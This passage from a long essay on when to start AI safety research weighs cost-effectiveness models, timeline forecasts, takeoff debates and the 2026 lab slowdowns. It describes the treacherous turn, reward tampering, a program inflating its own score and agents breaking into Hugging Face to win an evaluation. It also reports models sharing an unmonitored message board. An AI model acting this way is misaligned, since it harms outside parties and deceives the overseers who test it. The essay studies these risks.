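v(L) = p(L) × m(L)

Logarithmic returns make m proportional to 1/r, where r is the total amount of relevant work that people will do on the problem before AGI arrives. He also multiplied by n, which allows for nearsightedness by measuring how relevant a unit of work done now will turn out to be. So m is proportional to n/r. Dividing the value of work on the soon case by the value of work on the later case gives:

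v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The resource term has L on top because a problem that gets more work from other people gains less from an extra unit. A result above 1 favours work on the soon case. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each term from researchers at FHI:

| Term | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | How likely the two cases are | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
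| n(S)/n(L) | How relevant present work is to each case | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | How much work each case will receive in total | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the soon case is worth about three times as much as one on the later case, even though the later case is four to five times as likely.

The advantage of working on the soon case shrinks as more people move into it and r(S) rises, so it doesn't follow that everyone should work on it. With these medians, the two kinds of work become equally valuable once the soon case receives 33% as much total work as the later case, instead of 10%.

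The researchers at FHI were also cautious about dates. Their median of 0.22 for p(S)/p(L) implies an 18% chance of AGI within 20 years, if it was certain to arrive within 70. Müller and Bostrom's survey had median estimates of a 10% chance of AGI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040, and a straight line between those points gives about 39% by 2035. That would make p(S)/p(L) roughly 0.7 and the model's answer about 11.

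### When work attracts more work

The direct-value model assumes that work done now does not affect how much work other people do later. This leaves out the growth that Ord cared about most, so Cotton-Barratt built a second model at the opposite extreme. In this growth model, the total work on each problem grows exponentially because of the work and attention the problem has already received.

Suppose an extra project adds 1% to all the work that anyone has ever done on a problem. The total then stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been, however long it goes on growing. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same amount to the chance of success whether it is large or small, so the date of AGI makes no difference. What matters is how much work people have already done, h, because one project is a larger share of a smaller total:

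v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Five researchers estimated h(L)/h(S) at 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. The median estimate gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

Cotton-Barratt didn't think fields really grow like this, because growth has other causes and eventually levels off. The model leaves out both facts, and each omission favours the later case. The model also treats the two problems as separate, so work on one never attracts people to the other. He wasn't sure which case this favoured, but it probably undervalues the soon case. People who join to prepare for an early AGI can move on to longer-term work if it doesn't come, while someone halfway through a ten-year plan may have little to offer if AGI arrives early.

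The growth model's result in favour of the later case is also fragile. It reverses if p(S)/p(L) is more than a third, meaning that the soon case has more than a 25% chance of being the right one. With the survey's implied ratio of 0.7, the result would favour the soon case by a factor of about 2. The model also leaves out nearsightedness, perhaps because a project doesn't have to be well aimed to attract people. Putting the median nearsightedness factor of 1.5 back in would give 0.99, almost exactly a tie.

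### How much weight the estimates can bear

Cotton-Barratt drew four conclusions, on the assumption that the truth lies somewhere between his two models:

1. Work on the two cases is of broadly similar value. Neither is better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other.
2. Work on the later case is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and people should design it with that in mind. This is less clear for the soon case.
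3. The models weakly suggest paying more attention to the soon case.
4. Better estimates of the terms could be valuable, since switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the answer.

The fourth conclusion is, if anything, too mild. Cotton-Barratt didn't multiply the extreme estimates together, but the lowest estimates of all three terms in the direct-value model give 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.12, which makes work on the later case about eight times as valuable. The highest give 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153 in favour of the soon case. In the growth model, the answers range from 0.17 to 17. No one necessarily held all the lowest or all the highest estimates, so these ranges overstate the disagreement between individual people. Still, with results this far apart, the direct-value model is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for dividing up a budget.

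He ends his report by warning that the assumption of logarithmic returns "was doing quite a bit of work". If the chance of success instead rose with the square root of total work, x, an extra unit of work would raise that chance in proportion to 1/√x. Ten times as much work on the later case would then make an extra unit there about a third as valuable, rather than a tenth, and the direct-value model would give 1.04, which would remove the preference for the soon case.

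There are reasons to doubt that the assumption held for AI safety in 2015. Cotton-Barratt thought that it could break down near the beginning of a field, and AI safety was so new that two organisations had done almost all the work in 2014. The assumption also fails when part of the difficulty is known. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a routine part that takes 1,000 units of work. The first few hundred units can't complete the task, however easy the other part turns out to be. If making an AGI safe requires a lot of routine testing and engineering, a field with very little time may gain almost nothing from one more researcher.

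But his central point holds despite these doubts. In 2015 it was wrong to reason that people should prepare only for a late AGI because AGI would probably take more than 20 years. People can have good reason to prepare for an early AGI even if they don't expect one.

### How fast to spend the money

A funder's choice between spending and investing also depends on when AGI will arrive, and Cook and Corlouer designed their 2022 tool to take account of this. They imagine that one funder controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion on their estimate, and chooses how much to spend each year. The model works like this:

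1. The funder can spend money on research or on influence over the companies that develop AI. Money left over earns a return.
2. Spending has diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research.
3. Research becomes outdated and influence fades.
4. Research and influence together determine how prepared people are, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve.
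5. The tool weighs the chance of success in each year by the chance that AGI arrives in that year, and searches for the spending plan with the best overall result.

The best plan depends on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make it safe. In the easy case, people would have a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. In the medium case they would have 10%, and in the hard case 4%. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030:

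| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Every figure is higher than the 3% or less that funders were spending. Switching from spending 4% a year indefinitely to the best plan raises the chance of success by 39% (in relative terms) in the medium case with AGI around 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with AGI around 2050. Most of the benefit of timing the spending well therefore comes from worlds where AGI arrives early.

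The model has around 40 inputs. Cook supplied the estimates, and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Some of them strongly affect the best rate of spending, which rises if the risk of some other catastrophe is higher, if returns diminish more slowly or if the funder starts with more money. It also rises if each piece of research makes the next cheaper, or if each makes the next more expensive, as might happen in a field held up by a few hard problems. Cook and Corlouer were surprised that it rose when research became more expensive, and left the explanation for later work.

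One input is how quickly research goes out of date, which Ord worried about in 2014. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, between 1% and 30% of the research being done on large language models when they wrote would still be useful. But they chose a rate of loss of 3% a year, which would leave 43% of the research's value after 28 years. A rate that matched their guess would make early research look less valuable.

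In a later addition, Cook let nearly all the inputs vary and looked for plans that worked well across the range. The best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% after that. These results are better evidence than the headline figure of up to 35%, because no funder knows which inputs are correct. They still support spending faster than funders did at the time, though not dramatically.

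Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor treatment of research funded by others. If academics and companies will do most of the safety work anyway, when one funder spends its money hardly matters. The first version also assumed that invested money would grow steadily. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted across the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. The later version allowed capital to shrink.

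Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve also counts against Cotton-Barratt's argument. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is always worth more where people have done less, but on an S-shaped curve it is worth most near the middle and very little at the bottom, where people are too unprepared for it to help much. On the standard curve that Cook and Corlouer used, an extra unit of preparedness adds almost three times as much when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 10%, and about 250 times as much as when it is 0.1%. So if success is very unlikely should AGI arrive early, people should prepare for a later arrival even if they don't expect one.

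Cook and Corlouer found a case in which AGI probably arrives by 2030 but the funder should save money for worlds where it arrives later. This case required a very low initial chance of success, among other conditions, and saving was only occasionally the best choice in their model. So the argument for early work holds as long as an early AGI is dangerous but not hopeless. Many people who disagree about this argument may do so because they disagree about how hard the problem is.

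### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord returned to the subject of his 2014 essay. By then many people working on AI safety expected AGI within a few years, and he worried that they were giving too little weight to the possibility that it would take much longer.

Ord forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after his forecast. He thinks everyone should have a similarly wide range, because well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Many of those experts also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, well known for expecting AGI early, had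 a median of 2030 at the time, but gave a 10% chance of it arriving after 2050.

Ord distinguishes hedging against an early arrival of AGI from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. He thinks governments, universities and charities should hedge more. He fears that some people in AI safety are instead betting on early arrival by giving up on any plan that needs more than a few years.

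He gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. His examples of slow work that may be worth starting include founding an organisation, completing a PhD and rising through a government.

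The book calculation is only as reliable as the dates it uses. For someone with Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a book started in early 2026 would more likely than not come too late, and would keep less than half its value. Ord also acknowledges that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes direct work now more valuable. In some cases, he grants, this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Cotton-Barratt made the same point about neglect in 2015.

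Ord's other reason for taking long waits seriously is that the world will change. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the governments in power and the main AI methods may all be different. He points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. People who expect a long wait should therefore put less effort into plans that depend on the details of today's world. This extends the nearsightedness argument from the design of AI to politics and business.

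In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord kept his median of 2038 and said that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He wanted people to specialise, some in preparing for an early arrival and others for a late one. A person who prepares only for 2028 isn't making a mistake if enough other people are preparing for 2040. This is sensible advice for a field with many researchers, but it would have been much harder to follow in 2014.

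### The direct-value model with the forecasts of 2026

Estimates of when AGI will arrive have changed a lot since 2015, and not always in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists past forecasts by two of the project's members. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by the end of 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and late 2030 in January 2026. Eli Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2035 in January 2026.

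In November 2026 both men moved their forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was a report from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of AI having such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

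Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later forecast, based on a survey in April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The experts gave a 25% chance that AGI, if it did arrive, would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, had a median of 2047. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Beating top experts is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, so the difference in required ability doesn't explain why the November forecast is so much earlier.

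The table below applies Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model to both forecasts. It keeps the 2015 medians for the other two terms, whose product is 15. The first two rows use his original boundary, the end of 2035, and the last two use the end of 2027. The experts' probabilities for those years are rough because they are linearly interpolated between the survey's dates.

| Boundary and forecast | Chance of "soon" | Chance of "later" | p(S)/p(L) | Model's answer |
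|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2035, Forecasting Research Institute | 14% | 58% | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| End of 2035, Lifland and colleagues | At least 35–65% | At most 35–65% | At least 0.54–1.9 | At least 8–28 |
| End of 2027, Forecasting Research Institute | 2.4% | 69% | 0.035 | 0.5 |
| End of 2027, Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% | At most 35–65% | At least 0.54–1.9 | At least 8–28 |

With the original boundary, both forecasts favour work on the soon case. The slower forecast gives 3.6, almost the same as FHI's 3.3 in 2015, so the experts in 2026 see about as much chance of AGI in the nine and a half years to the end of 2035 as FHI's researchers saw in the full 20 years.

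The forecasts lead to different answers only when the boundary moves to the end of 2027. The November forecast then strongly favors work that pays off within a year, while the experts' forecast mildly favors work with a longer horizon. But the 2015 medians fit this boundary badly, because researchers can do much less work by the end of 2027 than in 20 years. The ratio r(L)/r(S) is therefore probably well above 10. If it is 20, the experts' forecast gives about 1 and no longer favors longer-term work.

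The slower forecast may be too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In the survey itself, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. But people can misjudge progress on software tasks and still be roughly right about when AI will outperform professionals in every office job.

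The fast forecast has critics too. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's findings are about how quickly AI can automate AI research. They don't show that an AI which excels at such research will soon outdo experts at everything else, because it may need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly. People with longer timelines usually dispute this step from AI research to other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at less than 50%, but not far below it.

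Deciding whether some people should prepare for a very early AGI doesn't require settling this argument. With the 2015 values for the other terms, an extra hour of work on the soon case is worth more than an extra hour on the later case if the soon case has more than about a 6% chance of being right. The November forecast would stay above that level even if Tadepalli's objection justified cutting it by three-quarters. It would matter more if a year of extra work couldn't make an AGI in 2027 any safer, and Mowshowitz comes close to arguing this. He has seen no plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it that soon, and he concludes that people need more time.

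## How much time and warning researchers would have once the systems exist

People who wanted to wait and people who wanted to start at once could agree that real systems would teach researchers a great deal, but they disagreed about what would happen once those systems existed. Karnofsky's plan to test AIs in a laboratory works only if enough time passes between the first AI worth testing and the first one that nobody can control, and if tests on the earlier AI reveal something true about the later one.

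### Alexander's reasons not to leave the problem to later researchers

Scott Alexander argued in 2015 for starting safety research immediately. He accepted that later researchers would understand AI better, but worried that what they saw might mislead them. Heroin affects rats much as it affects people. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to protect animal brains against it but never did, because the weakness caused no harm until a species was intelligent enough to make the drug. An AI that learns from rewards might similarly behave well when it is as intelligent as a dog, or even a person, only because it can't yet tamper with its reward.

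An AI might also behave well while it is weak because people could switch it off, then change its behaviour once nobody can stop it. Nick Bostrom named this pattern the treacherous turn. If people tell an AI to cure cancer, its best method while they can switch it off is to research medicines, which they will support. Once they can't stop it, the most effective method may be to kill everyone.

If an AI behaves well only because it can't yet tamper with its reward, researchers may be able to find the problem early by giving a weak system an easy way to tamper and watching what it does. A treacherous turn, in which an AI deliberately behaves well until it is ready to act, is much harder to test for, because an AI that understands its position will also behave well in the tests meant to catch it. Alexander thought people would need theory to predict such changes in advance. His argument is far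 stronger for an AI that is deliberately waiting than for one that merely lacks the ability to tamper.

His second reason was the possibility of a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days or months. The builders of a human-level AI could give it a calculator and all of Wikipedia, then run it a hundred times faster, so that it did a day's thinking in about fifteen minutes. It might learn computer science and improve its own code, and the improved version could then improve the code again. Researchers who had planned to test the first human-level AI exhaustively would not have time to finish.

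Alexander found some support for this in evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. He thought that was too little time for a new kind of brain to evolve, so most of the difficult steps may come before even rat-level intelligence. This suggests that a small change in design can greatly increase ability, but it is weak evidence of how long engineers would need to make that change.

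He also gave a reason that didn't depend on surprises. People had been thinking about Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general solution, and the median forecast at the time left 25 years to solve the whole class of problems that includes the wager.

### Hanson's condition for starting early

Robin Hanson agreed that a sudden takeoff would justify early work. In 2017 he wrote that law, competition and politics might fail to restrain an AI that grew so fast, and safety would then depend more on its initial design. But he thought such a takeoff was unlikely, and that many people who worried about AI had assumed it without much argument.

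In the scenario that Hanson and Yudkowsky called "foom", a small team finds a big improvement to its AI's architecture, and the improved AI helps the team find several more. Within hours or months, the team and its AI are more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Hanson pointed out that this requires one small project to outrun everybody else combined, including all the other AI projects. It would not be enough for machines to be very intelligent, to arrive soon, or even to make everything in the world economy progress faster.

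In a 2019 online discussion, he made the condition more general. He thought the case for waiting depended on how much warning people would get and how quickly they could move resources to the problem. Even if change was fast, waiting could still be reasonable if the signs came early enough.

Another participant turned this argument around, saying that if a gradual takeoff would give people enough evidence to raise ten times as much money, they should spend today's money on preparing for a sudden one. With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, an extra unit of work is then worth ten times as much in the sudden case, so preparing for a sudden takeoff is the better choice if its probability is above one in eleven. Someone can therefore think a sudden takeoff is unlikely and still prioritize preparing for it, provided that early work would help if it happened.

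The record so far fits Hanson's picture better than the story of an obscure team. General-purpose language models have been in wide public use since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which has given researchers four years to test them. No company has left the others far behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

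However, nobody has yet seen what happens after AIs take over AI research, the stage that worried Alexander and Yudkowsky most. A short lead could matter much more then, because if research sped up tenfold, a company three months ahead would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

### Reasons for urgency without a sudden takeoff

Wei Dai thought Hanson was wrong to treat a sudden takeoff as the main reason for concern. In 2019 he published a list of other reasons, which had been sitting in his drafts since 2017. They apply even if many AIs improve together:

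1. People's property rights probably won't survive once AIs are far more capable than people, even if no single AI is in charge.
2. Giving an AI the right goals, and making sure it keeps them, is an extra requirement that may be very costly to meet. If the first human-level AIs don't meet it, safer ones may be unable to compete.
3. AIs may take control of the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by human ones.
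4. By the time human-level AIs make the difficulty obvious, superintelligent ones may be close. They could change people's beliefs and values through propaganda or persuasive philosophical arguments.

The second reason most directly affects when to start, because it brings the deadline forward to when companies first deploy human-level AIs. One reader replied that an AI nobody can control is useless to its owner, so developers will work on control anyway. That is probably true of everyday control, since a company will notice if its AI ignores instructions. But the company may have much less reason to fund work on goals that would still be safe if the AI became more powerful than the company.

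Wei Dai also questioned Hanson's advice to save resources for later. A funder can invest money and have more of it later, but keeping researchers off the problem today doesn't produce more of them in ten years. He thought the field already lacked talented people more than money, and that later funders would have the same trouble turning money into researchers. He added that the safest approaches seemed to require solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century, so starting only after a clear ten-year warning would be "pretty hopeless".

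Hanson doubted that solving those philosophical problems would help much, and still preferred to wait for concrete systems. Both men could hold their positions without changing their views on the speed of takeoff. Even a slow takeoff may leave too little time if most of the remaining work is philosophy, but a few years with real systems could be enough if most of it is engineering.

### Whether people would recognise the signal

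Any plan to delay safety research needs a signal for when to start. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that there would never be one that everybody accepted. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reacted, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that they can leave without looking foolish. He expected every sign of approaching AGI to be more like the smoke, which people can always explain away.

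Yudkowsky gave examples of experts who did not foresee breakthroughs in their own fields. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples show that the people closest to a technology can sincerely believe it is decades away when it is almost finished, but they don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose cases where the experts were wrong.

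At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that programs wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which they had recently scored 50% to 60%. Within a few months, a new method reached about 70%.

His most useful demand was that people who say "later" should specify what they will do and what will make them start. He had noticed that people who planned to donate to his institute "next year" often postponed again when that year came. Hanson's answer, that people in the industry would notice problems as they arose, partly meets this demand but doesn't specify which problems would be reason to start.

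At the October 2013 meeting, according to MIRI's summary, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Events in 2026 gave each side some support. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing it down, in case they were needed. OpenAI's response, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the world might need to control the pace "at some point in the future".

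Outsiders didn't agree on what the warnings meant either. Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI a month earlier. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down. Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain open to argument. But more than a thousand insiders spoke publicly without waiting for agreement, so people don't always need a clear warning before they act.

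### What weaker systems revealed about stronger ones

The clearest warning so far also came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the breach as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its training, and Kahn (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks.

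Researchers had predicted this kind of failure from much simpler systems. In 2015 Alexander recalled an evolutionary program that was supposed to write good code and instead changed its own score to an absurdly high number. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot that hid dirt to earn its reward. No one could tell from these earlier cases when an AI would go as far as breaking into another company, or how.

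Improvements in ability have been easier to predict from earlier systems. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) extrapolated existing trends to project that by early 2027 AI agents might complete software tasks that take an expert a full working week. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two measures differ, but progress was roughly in line with the projection.

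The agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, so the break-in was not a treacherous turn. This is some evidence for Hanson's expectation that AIs will cause visible trouble before they can cause a catastrophe. But people have to look for such trouble to see it. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months during training, and that OpenAI detected it only after the break-in. Because it had the real system, OpenAI could have found the problem earlier.

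### Asking AI to solve the problem

In 2013 Karnofsky hoped that later AI would help make AI safe, but Yudkowsky doubted that the help would come in time or be safe to use. Steinhardt also doubted Karnofsky's premise. According to MIRI's summary, he thought that AIs below human level would not have a huge effect on the development of later ones.

Steinhardt was wrong on this point. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the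 code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

OpenAI presents this progress as a reason for hope about safety. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and could help build defences against dangerous AIs. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge the results. It adds that these benefits don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

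The AI Futures Project is much less hopeful. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". Even with those plans, the group doesn't think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development.

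How much AI agents would help researchers depends heavily on how easily people can check the agents' work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time. The person checks the result and redoes the task if it is wrong. If checking takes half an hour, the average time falls from 3 hours to about 2.1. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to about 3.1 hours, slightly longer than working without the agent. A researcher can often check a piece of code by running it. A proposed way to stop a superintelligent AI from deceiving people may take longer to check than to write, and the AI that wrote it may be the one people suspect of deception.

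AI helps with Yudkowsky's worry about time only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. If it makes both three times as fast, researchers will do the same amount of safety work before the dangerous point but in a third of the time, so they will be worse off on any step that has to wait for human judgement. The companies that own the AI agents largely decide which kind of research benefits more.

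### Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause

Bostrom now argues that much of the useful time for safety work comes after AGI exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what timing would be best for people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. With those numbers, launching it immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

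Waiting may still be better than launching immediately, if safety research reduces the danger in the meantime. In his simplest model of timing, the chance of catastrophe starts at p and falls at a steady continuous rate, r. Then

Best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the present death rate, 1/40 a year, and m₁ is the death rate after success, 1/1,400 a year. If the amount in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results:

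| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In this model, the longest worthwhile delays come when research reduces risk at a moderate rate. If research makes almost no difference, people die while they wait and gain very little, and if it works very fast, they don't have to wait long. When the remaining risk is 20%, waiting is worthwhile only while research removes more than about 9% of it a year. When the remaining risk is 5%, research has to remove more than about 37% of it a year.

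Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Before AGI exists, researchers can develop theories and study weaker systems, but they can't test AGI itself, so he expects moderate progress. Once they have it, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. He calls the result a "safety windfall". He expects progress to be very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, back to about its old rate for several years, and then very slow.

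When progress is concentrated in this way, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years after reaching AGI and then launch it. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than people otherwise would.

This model formalizes Karnofsky's case for the laboratory, and it assumes the windfall rather than deriving it. Bostrom's reasons for expecting the windfall are plausible, but he has no measurements of how much faster safety research becomes once the system exists. He also fixes the size of the windfall in each scenario, regardless of what researchers did beforehand. But a team that already has good methods for examining an AI will probably learn much more in its first month with one, which is a reason to do early research even if most of the progress comes late.

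The treacherous turn is also a serious problem for the plan. Bostrom adds safety tests to one version of the model, and assumes that a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails any given test 80% of the time. An AI that was hiding its aims until it could act on them would pass every test, and people might then launch it early because of the good results.

Bostrom's choice to count only people who are already alive also favours speed. If future generations count as well, extinction is a much greater loss, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can then be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

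Finally, someone has to be able to pause development at the right moment. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months. A longer pause would need rivals or governments to cooperate, and he lists many ways this could go wrong. For example, a pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Computers might also keep improving during the pause, causing a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

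The AI Futures Project wants AI development to slow down well before the most dangerous stage, rather than rely on companies to race there and then stop. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research.

### How much time a short delay buys

Amodei has come to want a slower approach, though he still rejects a full stop. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and security, and he said no incident had prompted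 the decision. In the same essay, he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

He described six weeks as a very substantial delay in such a close race, and it may be for Anthropic's commercial position. But Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project, using its model, estimates the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and the company can use much of what it learns once training begins.

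Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues expect this to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up. In their model, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, which they estimate would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Even that is at the short end of the pauses Bostrom has in mind.

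These delays also depend on each company's goodwill. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that companies needed to slow down in a predictable way that others could verify. He also wanted them to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment and other safety-related projects. If 100 people worked on these projects for only the six-week delay, they would do about eleven and a half years of work, or nearly three years' worth for the four technical researchers MIRI had in March 2015. Hanson correctly predicted that people who waited would have far more resources. But the extra staff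 can't give Anthropic more than a few extra days for any step that has to follow another.

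## What the early technical research turned out to be worth

By December 2026, people could check the forecasts of 2013–2016 against a decade of results. The early research could have proved useful if engineers used its results in real systems, if a problem it described in theory later appeared in a machine, or if later researchers built on its definitions or methods, even if nobody used the original results.

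If Ord was right about nearsightedness, most specific results from early research would not apply to the systems people built. Soares and Fallenstein expected theory about almost any advanced AI to still apply if the design changed. Karnofsky expected the useful work to begin once researchers had AIs to test.

Supporters of MIRI's theory also had different ideas of what success would be. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls this research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Some people hoped it would reduce confusion about how an AI reasons, so that builders could predict and fix its faults, and clear concepts might be enough for that. Others hoped for a theory precise enough to build an agent from, but nobody has built one that way.

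### Two of MIRI's results

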